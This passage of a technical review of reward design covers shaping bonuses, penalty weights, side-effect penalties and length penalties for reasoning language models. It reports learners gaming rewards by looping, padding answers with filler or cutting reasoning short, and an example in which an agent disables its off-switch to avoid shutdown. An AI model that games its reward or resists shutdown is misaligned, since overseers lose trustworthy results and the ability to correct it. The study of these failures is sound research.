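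Loops also appeared with a valid potential. In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned, and nearly all their training episodes timed out. In those runs, episodes that timed out earned an undiscounted total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while those that reached the goal earned only 2.11 to 2.14. This difference was an obvious reason to suspect the per-step part.

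These results come from two small tasks and one configuration of PPO. *RECREG* (2026) reports similar harm on another small grid, where an automatically generated potential made one algorithm settle on a worse policy and another collapse to a policy that earned no reward.

### Shifting every potential by a constant

A designer can try to remove the bias in the per-step part of the bonus by adding a constant k to the potential of every non-final state. The differences in potential between these states stay the same, but the bonus for each step between them changes by (γ − 1)k. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such a shift helps Q-learning.

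Suppose all Q-values start at the same number, Q₀. The first time the learner tries an action, its new estimate is the reward, including the bonus, plus γQ₀. The Q-value therefore rises only if

$$r + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_0$$

Ideally, steps towards the goal pass this test and other steps fail. If bad steps also pass, the learner keeps repeating whatever action it tried first. If good steps also fail, it abandons each action after trying it and has to work through all the others.

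The initial Q-values can slow learning even when the potential is perfect. On a 25×25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as potentials, which makes the shaped reward for every optimal action zero. The learner quickly found a good policy when its Q-values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential by k = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀, where r is the task reward on an ordinary step and Q₀ is the starting value. Since a potential acts like an addition to the starting values, this shift in effect moves them to r/(1 − γ), the return from receiving r forever. In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, they tried several shifts for each starting value, and only the one given by this formula led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

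The shift can cause problems when episodes end. With a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and Q-values starting at zero, the shift k is −20. Final states keep a potential of zero, so ending an episode anywhere brings a bonus of roughly 20, even if the learner has run out of time. In some runs the learner improved very quickly, while in others it kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

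Müller and Kudenko also tested shifts with a deep Q-network (DQN), which stores Q-values in a neural network, on two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, each step gives a reward of -1. The shift that cancelled this penalty gave the best policies, and the only other setting that solved the task reliably was no shift. In Cart Pole, where a cart must balance a pole and each step gives a reward of 1, shifts that raised the reward further ruined learning. These results extend the idea beyond grids, though both problems are small.

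Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried adding 1 to the shortest-path potential in their looping runs, so that standing still near the goal brought a small penalty instead of a reward. This shift also deducted about 0.9 from the reward for the step into the goal. Two of ten runs still never learned, and the average success rate was 0.61, compared with 0.65 before the shift and 0.94 without any bonus. The per-step reward for standing still therefore doesn't explain the loops alone. One possible cause is the critic, which has to predict V − Φ when the reward includes the bonus. Φ depends on the learner's position on the full map, which a 5×5 view may not reveal. Another is that the training code rescales rewards according to how much they vary, so the bonus also affects the scale of the task reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested neither explanation, and they planned the shift experiment only after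 seeing the loops.

### Evidence from larger tasks

Outside grid worlds, the gains in speed have often been small. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trading game with a known solution, so PPO could use the optimal values as potentials. In each of five matched pairs, one network trained with the bonus and one without. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with the bonus, but the 95% interval was −5.00 to 8.14, and only three of the five pairs improved. The rewards on individual steps became about 75% more variable. Even with a perfect potential, a single noisy step may give little information about whether an action was good.

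In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train policies on problems from nine planning domains, such as stacking blocks and routing vehicles. Policies trained with potentials based on a standard estimate of the distance to the goal solved 41.6% of the problems, against 40.4% for those rewarded only at the end. Shaping helped most with stacking blocks (70.2% against 62.9%), but gave slightly worse results in some other domains, and the solutions were often much longer. With three runs per method, the overall difference is too small to be strong evidence that shaping helps.

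In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. They added terms for an upright body, a target height and well-aligned leg joints, either directly to the reward or as potentials. The potentials sped up learning only marginally, but the variance between ten runs was about half that of the other methods. When they varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its usual value, performance changed far less with the potentials. With large direct bonuses, the robot sacrificed running performance to collect them.

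The robot's running height shows how a preference, given as a direct bonus, differs from a hint, given as a potential. With the direct bonus, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60. With the potential, it ran at 0.639 metres, so the target influenced the final behaviour less. A hint can still change the final gait by keeping the robot from learning a bad habit. Without either kind of bonus, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, which may have helped it avoid falls early in training and later hindered fast turns. Both kinds of bonus corrected this.

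Jeon and colleagues departed from the theorem in one way. They found that the discount factor in the bonus made learning unstable, so they set that factor to 1 and kept the learner's own at 0.99. This removes the per-step part of the bonus and leaves only the progress part. They gave up the theorem's strict guarantee for faster and more stable training.

The learner can also supply its own potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) multiply the learner's current estimate of each state's value by a fixed number η and use the result as the potential, which changes as the estimates improve. On 40 Atari video games, this improved DQN's performance by more than 10% in 21 games and worsened it in six. These counts favour the method because they use the best of six values of η for each game. A single value of about 2 worked best overall.

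Their proof that learning converges requires η to be below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 when γ = 0.99, while the Atari runs used values from 0.5 to 10. The limit may be too strict, since values about three times higher cut the number of updates by roughly 20% on a 7×7 grid. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open problem how the speed at which such bonuses change relates to the learner's stability.

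### When guidance provably saves experience

Proving that guidance speeds up learning requires an assumption about how good the guidance is. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) assume that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value of each state, and that multiplying it by some number β ≥ 1 never gives less than the true optimal value. Their result concerns a modified version of a learner that explores by giving rarely tried actions a temporary bonus. They make the bonus grow with the estimated values of the states that an action leads to, and they cap the learner's own value estimates at βṼ(s).

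The cap lets the learner rule out parts of the environment. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 0.6, and another action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state whose cap is 0.4. At first the exploration bonus may make that other action look attractive. After enough tries the bonus shrinks, the action's estimated value falls below 0.6, and the learner stops choosing it. The learner also stops visiting states it can reach only through such actions.

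Gupta and colleagues measure learning efficiency by regret, the total return lost compared with acting optimally from the first episode. Without guidance, the main term of the standard regret bound grows with the square root of the product of the number of states and the number of episodes. With guidance, that term depends only on the states that the estimates can't rule out, so ruling out three quarters of the states would halve it, other things being equal. Accurate estimates also make the term depend less on episode length.

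This theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary potential-based bonus, because its guidance enters through exploration and the cap. The experiments also used only small mazes, with estimates made by distorting the true optimal values. Guidance helped most when the learner started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because the learner could avoid exploring the other half. It helped much less when the corridor led only one way, because there was little to rule out.

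The same consideration can help a designer choose a potential. It should guide the learner past the place where it would get stuck on its own, as the shortest-path potential did in the lava task. By the theorem, even a poor choice doesn't change the optimum, but the learner may still fail to reach it. A single successful run is weak evidence of a good choice. In the wall task with the smaller view, seven of the ten shortest-path runs learned almost perfectly, so a designer who tried just one would probably have missed the problem. Several runs with the bonus and several without would have been much more likely to reveal it.

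## Reward terms that change what the learner aims at

If the designer wants the trained delivery robot to take the quiet route, a potential-based bonus won't help, because it leaves the short route worth 0.2 more. The designer has to add a term that can change which policy is best. The simplest is a fixed bonus b for every delivery by the quiet route, which makes that route worth 0.8 + b while the short route stays at 1.0. The fully trained robot always takes the short route if b is below 0.2 and the quiet route if b is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the routes tie and any mixture of the two is optimal.

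### Why the choice switches all at once

One might expect a bonus of 0.1 to send at least some deliveries along the quiet route. It doesn't, because the expected return is linear in the policy's probabilities. If the robot takes the quiet route with probability p, its expected return is

$$p(0.8+b) + (1-p)\times 1.0 = 1 + p(b-0.2)$$

Plotted against p, this is a straight line, so unless the line is flat its highest point is at p = 0 or p = 1. Raising b tilts the line, and the best p jumps from 0 to 1 when the slope changes sign. (A penalty on the policy's own probabilities, such as a KL penalty, bends the line into a curve, so the best p can move gradually.)

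With more options, the robot's behaviour can jump more often as the penalty weight changes. Suppose the designer subtracts β from the reward for each unit of noise. The short route makes one unit, the quiet route none, and a new middle route half a unit. If the middle route has a task reward of 0.95, the three routes score 1 − β, 0.8 and 0.95 − 0.5β respectively. The robot switches to the middle route at β = 0.1 and to the quiet one at β = 0.3. But if the middle route's task reward is only 0.88, the designer can't make it the best choice by adjusting β. It overtakes the short route at β = 0.24, and by then the quiet route is already ahead of both.

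Limited training can hide the jump. In the basic policy-gradient method, the robot's preference shifts towards the better-rewarded route at an average rate proportional to the gap between the two rewards. A bonus of 0.21 leaves a gap of 0.01, so the robot shifts towards the quiet route 20 times more slowly than it would shift towards the short route without the bonus. If training stops early, the robot may still be using both routes, and the designer could mistake this mixture for the policy that longer training would produce.

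### How much task reward a penalty can cost

Wu and colleagues prove three results about penalty weights. Their own penalty is a KL divergence between outcomes, but the proofs hold for any fixed cost c(s, a) between 0 and some maximum C_max, in a task with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1. The learner receives r − βc at each step, so it maximises J(π) − βC(π), where J(π) is the expected task return of a policy π and C(π) is its expected discounted total cost. The best policy for the task alone is π₀, and the best policy with the penalty is π_β.

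The first result limits the loss of task return. Since π_β is the best policy with the penalty, it scores at least as well as π₀ does:

$$J(\pi_\beta) - \beta C(\pi_\beta) \;\ge\; J(\pi_0) - \beta C(\pi_0)$$

Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi_0) - J(\pi_\beta) \;\le\; \beta\,[C(\pi_0) - C(\pi_\beta)] \;\le\; \frac{\beta\, C_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The last step holds because a cost of C_max at every time step, forever, has a discounted total of C_max/(1 − γ). The middle expression shows that the learner gives up at most β units of task return for each unit of cost it avoids.

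With γ = 0.99, costs of up to 1 and β = 0.01, the loss is at most 1. That is small if the task gives a reward of 1 on every step, because the full return is then 100. But if the task gives only a single reward of 1 at a distant goal, the learner could abandon the task without exceeding this bound, because the full return is no more than 1.

There is also a weight below which the old policy is safe. Suppose every state has a single best action, and its Q-value is at least Δ above that of any other action there. The same actions remain best if

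$$\frac{\beta\, C_{max}}{1-\gamma} < \Delta$$

This is because the penalty lowers each action's Q-value by an amount between zero and the left-hand side. Even if it lowers the best action's Q-value by the full amount and leaves another action's unchanged, the best action still has the higher Q-value.

For the delivery robot with its two original routes, this condition gives the exact switching point of 0.2. It is also exact in a one-step example from Wu and colleagues, where the learner can give up a reward of 1 to avoid a KL cost of log 4, and switches at β = 1/log 4 ≈ 0.72. In longer tasks the condition is often far stricter than necessary, because it assumes the worst case, in which the best action brings the full cost at every step and its rival brings none. With Δ = 0.2, C_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, it guarantees safety only for weights below 0.002. The condition is also hard to check before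 training, because Δ depends on the optimal Q-values, which the designer seldom knows by then. If two actions tie for best, Δ is zero and no positive weight meets the condition.

The third result describes very large weights. Let π_C be a policy with the lowest possible total cost, C_min, and suppose that task rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. Comparing π_β with π_C in the same way as before gives

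$$\beta\,[C(\pi_\beta) - C_{min}] \;\le\; J(\pi_\beta) - J(\pi_C) \;\le\; \frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

Dividing by β shows that the excess cost of π_β shrinks to zero as β grows. Since the left-hand side is never negative, π_β achieves at least as much task return as any lowest-cost policy. In the limit, the learner minimises the cost and uses the task reward only to choose among the lowest-cost policies.

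A heavily penalised learner minimises the total discounted cost over time. Wu and colleagues compare an action that has no immediate cost but leads to a cost of 1 on every later step with an action that has an immediate cost of 1 and none afterwards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the totals are 9 and 1, so the learner chooses the second action.

The effect of the penalty weight β depends on the scale of the task reward. Multiplying both the task reward and β by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, so β = 1 may be a heavy penalty in one task and a negligible one in another.

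Wu and colleagues call these arguments standard and their own experiment descriptive. They trained PPO on a MiniGrid task in which the learner must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The average success rate over three runs was 98% with a penalty that grew with the distance to the goal, weighted at 0.01, and 90.5% without the penalty. They do not report the spread between runs. Before weighting, the penalty never fell below 2.76, even at the goal, so the learner was penalised at every step. The improvement may have come from this pressure to finish quickly rather than from the information about distance.

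Even a constant penalty can change which policy is best. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, notes that adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all courses of action from a given state last equally long, which is rarely true of tasks with a goal. Suppose a goal worth 1 is 30 steps away, lava that ends the episode is one step away, and each step carries a penalty of 0.05. Without discounting, walking to the goal gives a return of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while stepping into the lava gives a higher return of −0.05.

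### Bonuses that a learner can collect repeatedly

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a bicycle that rode in circles, the classic case of an unintended optimum. In Klassen's simplified version, a step right earns 2, including the bonus, and a step back earns −1. If the learner discounts future rewards, whether going back and forth beats reaching the goal depends on the discount factor γ.

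Suppose the learner is one step from the goal, where it can take the final reward of 100. If it instead steps back and forth forever, it receives −1, 2, −1, 2 and so on, with a discounted total of

$$\frac{2\gamma - 1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is about 49 when γ = 0.99 and about 124 when γ = 0.996, so a bonus that is harmless at the first setting ruins the learned behaviour at the second. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the learner plan further ahead could bring the loop back without changing the reward.

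A bonus that the learner can collect only once is worth at most its face value, but a bonus of f on every step is worth up to f/(1 − γ). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* gives a recent example from the same key-and-door task. A language model wrote a reward function that gave 0.02 for every step forward. With γ = 0.99, this bonus is worth up to 2, while reaching the goal in MiniGrid gives a reward of at most 1. The learner walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

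A designer can catch some of these mistakes before training by calculating the returns of a few possible episodes. Knox describes a car that earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and then loses 1 in a crash, for a return of 3. A car that stays parked gets 0. Knox and colleagues made this comparison for nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven gave a higher return to a drive that crashes halfway than to staying parked.

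The designer has to get the relative sizes of the rewards right, as well as their order. Suppose a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one drive in ten still averages 4 per drive, so driving is better than staying parked. Staying parked is better only if more than one drive in six ends in a crash. If the designer would accept only a much lower risk than that, the crash penalty is too small.

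### What experts do when they design rewards

Practitioners seldom derive a reward from calculations like these. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To observe the process, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to design a reward for a small task. All 30 had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students.

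The task took place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. On each step the learner had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The aim was for the learner to be free of hunger on as many of the 200 steps in each episode as possible. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the aim exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

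Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it achieved the real aim as well as the best policy under the simple reward did. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of submissions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, so more than half of the participants had submitted a reward for a different task in at least some layouts.

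One participant assigned −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and 1 to being neither. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. To compare the two policies roughly, suppose food and water are nine steps apart. A learner that goes back and forth eats for about 10 steps at 1 each before it gets thirsty, walks to the water for 9 steps at −1, and walks back for 9 steps at 0.3. That yields 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way back. Staying at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and at least 0.17 on average.

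The participant had rated how good each state was, and 83% of participants described doing the same. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The learner maximises total reward, so it may gain more from a mildly good state it can stay in than from a very good one it has to keep leaving.

Trial and error also tended to fit the reward to one training setup. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. They retested all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a discarded reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. In one case, the agent went without hunger for about 138,000 steps over training with the discarded reward, and about 1,000 with the submitted one.

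A larger computer experiment supports this finding. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning with 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the learner achieved the real aim. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order). One reward gave about 13,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.99 and 94,000 at γ = 0.8. Good results with one setup are therefore weak evidence that a reward describes the task. All of this comes from one small task, though, and participants with more than an hour might have caught some of their errors.

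Language models can now carry out the same trial and error. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, a model that received a list of common mistakes and revised its reward up to three times after short test runs reached 97.6% success on the key-and-door task, compared with 58.3% for a single attempt without the list. When both versions got the same advice, none of the six differences between them, across three models and two tasks, remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

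### Penalising side effects without listing them

Careful arithmetic can't help with a harm that the designer never thought of. Side-effect penalties try to cover such harms by charging the learner for unnecessary changes to its environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward as

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

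Here s′ is a baseline state, how things would otherwise have been, and d measures how far the actual state deviates from it. If walking around a vase takes a robot only a few extra seconds, even a modest penalty makes the detour worthwhile. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but a large enough task reward outweighs the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward.

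A simple choice for d is how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Once the learner has broken one vase, however, getting back is impossible and the penalty is already at its maximum, so breaking another 99 costs nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, which averages over all states s:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

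Relative reachability penalises the learner for making states harder to reach. R(x; y) measures how easily the learner can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1. If an action puts 10 of 100 previously reachable states out of reach, the penalty is 0.1, and if it puts 40 out of reach, the penalty is 0.4. In one test, the learner had to push a box out of its way, either sideways or into a corner. A simpler measure gave both pushes the maximum penalty because the learner couldn't fully undo either. Relative reachability penalises the corner push more, because the box can never leave the corner.

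Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look instead at how well the learner could still pursue other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions and learns the optimal Q-values Qᵢ for each. The penalty for an action is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing (∅):

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

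The learner divides this by the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts it from the task reward. The auxiliary rewards need not include the one the designer should have written, because a broken machine makes many different goals harder to achieve, probably including the right one. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly drawn auxiliary rewards were enough to discourage side effects in small grids.

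### What the learner compares its actions with

The baseline can matter as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in two grids, each with a conveyor belt. In one grid, the belt carries sushi to a person who eats it. In the other, the learner earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls off the end and breaks.

| Baseline | What the learner compares the current state with | Resulting behaviour |
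|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state at the beginning of the episode | Takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody eats it |
| Inaction | The state if it had done nothing all episode | Saves the vase, collects the reward, then puts the vase back on the belt |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if it had done nothing on the last step | Leaves the sushi alone and keeps the vase safe |

With the starting state as baseline, the learner is penalised for any lasting change, including changes that other people make. The inaction baseline avoids this but creates a different problem. The vase would have broken if the learner had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. If the penalty is 0.1 per step and 15 steps remain, keeping the vase safe brings a total penalty of 1.5, which outweighs a reward of 1 for saving it. The learner can stop the penalty by putting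 the vase back where it will break. With stepwise inaction, the learner is penalised only once for each change, so it gains nothing by undoing its work.

In these experiments, stepwise inaction avoided both problems when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility. The simple measure still failed the box test with every baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe the grids as simplistic and regard passing these tests as a bare minimum for a safe and useful learner.

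Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the learner puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing on the last step would not have saved it. Simulating doing nothing from both states and comparing what happens later fixes this, but it requires a model of the environment.

Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be. In their example, the learner will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step it stays on. A comparison one step ahead shows that disabling the switch on the first step changes the attainable value by only 1, because the learner could still disable it on the next. A comparison with actual shutdown gives a change of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. The version of their method without a model of the environment failed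 this test for that reason.

The penalty applies to increases in attainable value as well as decreases, because a learner that avoids shutdown can achieve more afterwards. If only decreases were penalised, the learner would be free to disable its off-switch. The drawback is that the learner is also penalised for repairing accidental damage, since repairs change what it can achieve.

The weight λ also has a threshold. In most of these grids, reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. No auxiliary reward is attainable after that, so the penalty equals the sum it is divided by, and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the learner never finishes, whatever the grid's layout. When λ is too small, the side effects return. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the learner does something useful. This is still trial and error, but the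 early mistakes are failures to act. The best policy changes in jumps, however, so the last reduction might bring back a serious side effect.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the system runs. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and uses conformal methods, which tune a threshold from observed results to keep errors near a chosen rate. This guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. The guarantee suits small, frequent harms better than a single irreversible one, which could barely change the long-run rate.

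## Rewarding short answers in language models

Reasoning language models write out their working before they answer, and they can use thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) on one question. In the usual training for mathematics, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a correct answer after 50 tokens gets the same reward as one after 2,000. Generating tokens takes time and money, so many designers want reasoning that is no longer than a question needs. They seldom know how long that is, so they have to express the preference through something they can count.

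Most of the training runs below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method without a critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, often 16. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage replaces the return in the update, so an answer becomes more likely only if its reward is above the group's average. In the formulas, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is the number of tokens.

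### A fixed charge per token

The simplest form subtracts an amount proportional to length, where L is the maximum length:

$$r = c - \lambda\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

With λ = 0.3 and L = 8,192, an answer of 4,096 tokens receives a penalty of 0.15. If the model solves a hard question one time in ten after that much reasoning, its expected reward is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, while an immediate guess that is always wrong receives about 0. Guessing gives a higher expected reward whenever 4,096 tokens of reasoning would raise the model's chance of success by less than 15 percentage points.

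In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and tested it on the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated from the accuracy and mean length using the formula. It ignores a separate reward for correct formatting.

| Stage | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Approximate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
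| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 | 0.68 |
| Step 400 | 86.8% | 3,279 | 0.75 |
| Step 1,200 | 68.0% | 561 | 0.66 |

At step 400 the length penalty was working well. By step 1,200 the model hardly reasoned at all, and it solved none of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a high-school maths competition, down from 30% before training. Its estimated reward was also lower than before training. A learner that maximised this reward would have stayed near the middle row of the table, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the collapse.

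GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be part of the explanation. Suppose the model writes two wrong answers to a question, one of 3,000 tokens and one of 3,100. Their rewards differ by less than 0.004, but normalisation turns them into +1 and −1, just as if one answer had been right. Making λ a hundred times smaller wouldn't change this. Normalisation also limits the size of these values (to less than 4 in a group of 16), so the updates don't explode when the lengths become similar, contrary to Lee and colleagues' description. They are still full-strength updates based only on length, though. *APR* (2026) describes the same problem in groups where every answer is correct. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids it by training only on groups that contain both right and wrong answers.

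He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, applied a heavier length penalty (λ = 1) to Qwen3-4B. At first, the model's reasoning became shorter without losing accuracy. Later, its average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. They suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

In the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), a length penalty almost eliminated reasoning from a model that predicts a shopper's next search from their recent activity. Trained for quality alone, the model scored 73.2% with a median of 62 reasoning tokens. With the length penalty, it scored 72.8% with only 6 tokens partway through training, but by the end only 0.2% of its outputs contained explicit reasoning and its score had fallen to 64.8%. The grading model rated the final version's searches higher for expression than those of the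 version trained without the penalty (0.81 against 0.76), but about half as high for fitting the shopper's behaviour (0.39 against 0.76).

### A target length

A designer can instead charge for any distance from a target length ℓ_T:

$$r = c - \lambda\,|\ell - \ell_T|$$

Suppose the target is 4,000 tokens, λ is 0.0002, and the model finds the right answer after 1,000 tokens. If it stops there, its reward is 0.4. If it adds 3,000 tokens of filler, its reward is 1. The filler adds 0.6 to the reward whether or not the answer is right. RecGPT rejects exact targets for this reason.

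In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) encountered padding in a model that made judgements on Netflix data, such as whether a user's query was sensitive. Here the designers wanted longer reasoning, because training on correctness alone had shortened it and made the judgements worse. They measured quality by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives "yes" and "no" cases equal weight.

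| Reward | Approximate tokens | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 300 | 0.805 |
| c | 170 | 0.749 |
| c + λℓ | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| c + λ min(0, ℓ − ℓ_T) | 990 | 0.760 |
| c + λℓ if correct and below the target, otherwise c | 980 | 0.851 |

With the uncapped bonus, the model repeated meaningless text until it hit the token limit. With a penalty for falling short of the target length, it wrote coherent filler and then guessed. Giving the bonus only for correct answers produced the best judgements. But that formula gives the highest reward to the longest correct answer below the target, and the model's answers settled just below 1,000 tokens, some of which may still have been padding.

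He and colleagues also tried a bonus per token and found more repetition late in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes repetition to rewards for surface features such as length, combined with a weak KL penalty.

Penalising only answers that exceed a length limit gives the model no reason to pad shorter ones. In the simplest version, a correct answer above the limit earns nothing, just like a wrong one, so the model can gain by cutting its reasoning short on hard questions. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared such limits with ordinary GRPO. A limit of about 4,000 tokens hardly affected accuracy on MATH-500 (86.5% against 87.2%), but it reduced accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 from 41.0% to 32.5%. Doubling the limit raised the AIME result only to 34.8%.

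### A charge only on correct answers

If wrong answers always earn zero, a model can't gain by being wrong more quickly:

$$r = c\,(1 - \gamma\ell)$$

With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer earns 0.8 after 2,000 tokens and 0.4 after 6,000. Guessing can still have a higher expected reward than reasoning if guesses are often right. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when it reasons for 6,000 tokens and 40% when it guesses after 100. Its expected reward is 0.32 for reasoning and about 0.40 for guessing.

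*Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found that a linear length penalty cut one small model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, from 1,700 tokens to 224, while the model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%.

Lee and colleagues gave correct answers up to 0.3 extra reward for being short, and trained twice with different random seeds. One run ended at 84.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens, while the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens. They call the first run stable, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 30.0% to 10.0%.

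Lee and colleagues also trained three models with an added length term for wrong answers, at weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. All three models collapsed, and the team concludes that such a term causes collapse even at tiny weights. The evidence for this is weak, because one of the two runs without the term collapsed just as badly. Their formula for the term also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, which doesn't fit their explanation.

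Peng and colleagues identify another problem, which they call dilution. Suppose n of the G answers in a group are correct, with a mean length of L̄. Wrong answers add nothing to the group's total, so the mean reward is (n/G)(1 − γL̄). Subtracting this from the reward of a correct answer with length ℓᵢ gives

$$A_i = \left(1-\frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar L\right)$$

The formula compares ℓᵢ with a fraction of L̄, the typical length of a correct answer, though ideally it would use L̄ itself. If 2 of 8 answers are correct and average 4,000 tokens, it compares ℓᵢ with 1,000 tokens. With γ = 0.0001, the advantage of a correct answer of exactly average length then falls by 0.3, from 0.75 to 0.45.

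Dilution leaves the gap between two correct answers unchanged, because GRPO subtracts the same mean from both. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens shorter still scores 0.1 higher. But an average correct answer now scores only 0.6 higher than a wrong one, instead of 1, so saving 1,000 tokens counts for a sixth as much as being correct, instead of a tenth.

Peng and colleagues therefore judge correctness across the whole group and length only among the correct answers. They also multiply the length part by n/G, so it counts less on hard questions. With both changes, a model reached 26.5% on AIME 2025. When they judged length across the whole group instead, accuracy was 25.4%, a difference of about a third of a problem. The answers also became longer, although one would expect shorter answers from the dilution argument. Removing the factor n/G reduced accuracy more, to 21.9%.

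### A charge relative to other answers

Some questions need more working than others, and a fixed γ ignores this. A method called RLOO-LP compares each correct answer with other correct answers to the same question:

$$r = c\left[1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - m}{s}\right)\right]$$

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, m = 3,000 and s = 1,000, an answer of 2,000 tokens gets a reward of about 0.95 and one of 4,000 gets about 0.85. If the model halves the length of every answer, m and s also halve, and those same two rewards go to answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The model therefore still gets a higher reward for shorter-than-average answers, however short the average becomes.

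Li and colleagues trained with this kind of length penalty at two weights. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 76.0% with one weight and 60.5% with the other, while answers shortened from 5,788 tokens to about 1,300. On AIME 2024, accuracy stayed at about 41%. The penalty may have reduced accuracy more on MATH-500 because that test is easier, so a model gets more answers right, and only correct answers are penalised.

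The developers of the Kimi k1.5 model used a scale that runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer in a group to −0.5 for the longest, except that a wrong answer never scores above zero. A group with lengths between 3,000 and 3,010 tokens gets the same spread of scores as one with lengths between 1,000 and 9,000. Li and colleagues report that training with this form collapsed. They blame the fact that it adds the length term to the task reward, and propose multiplying instead:

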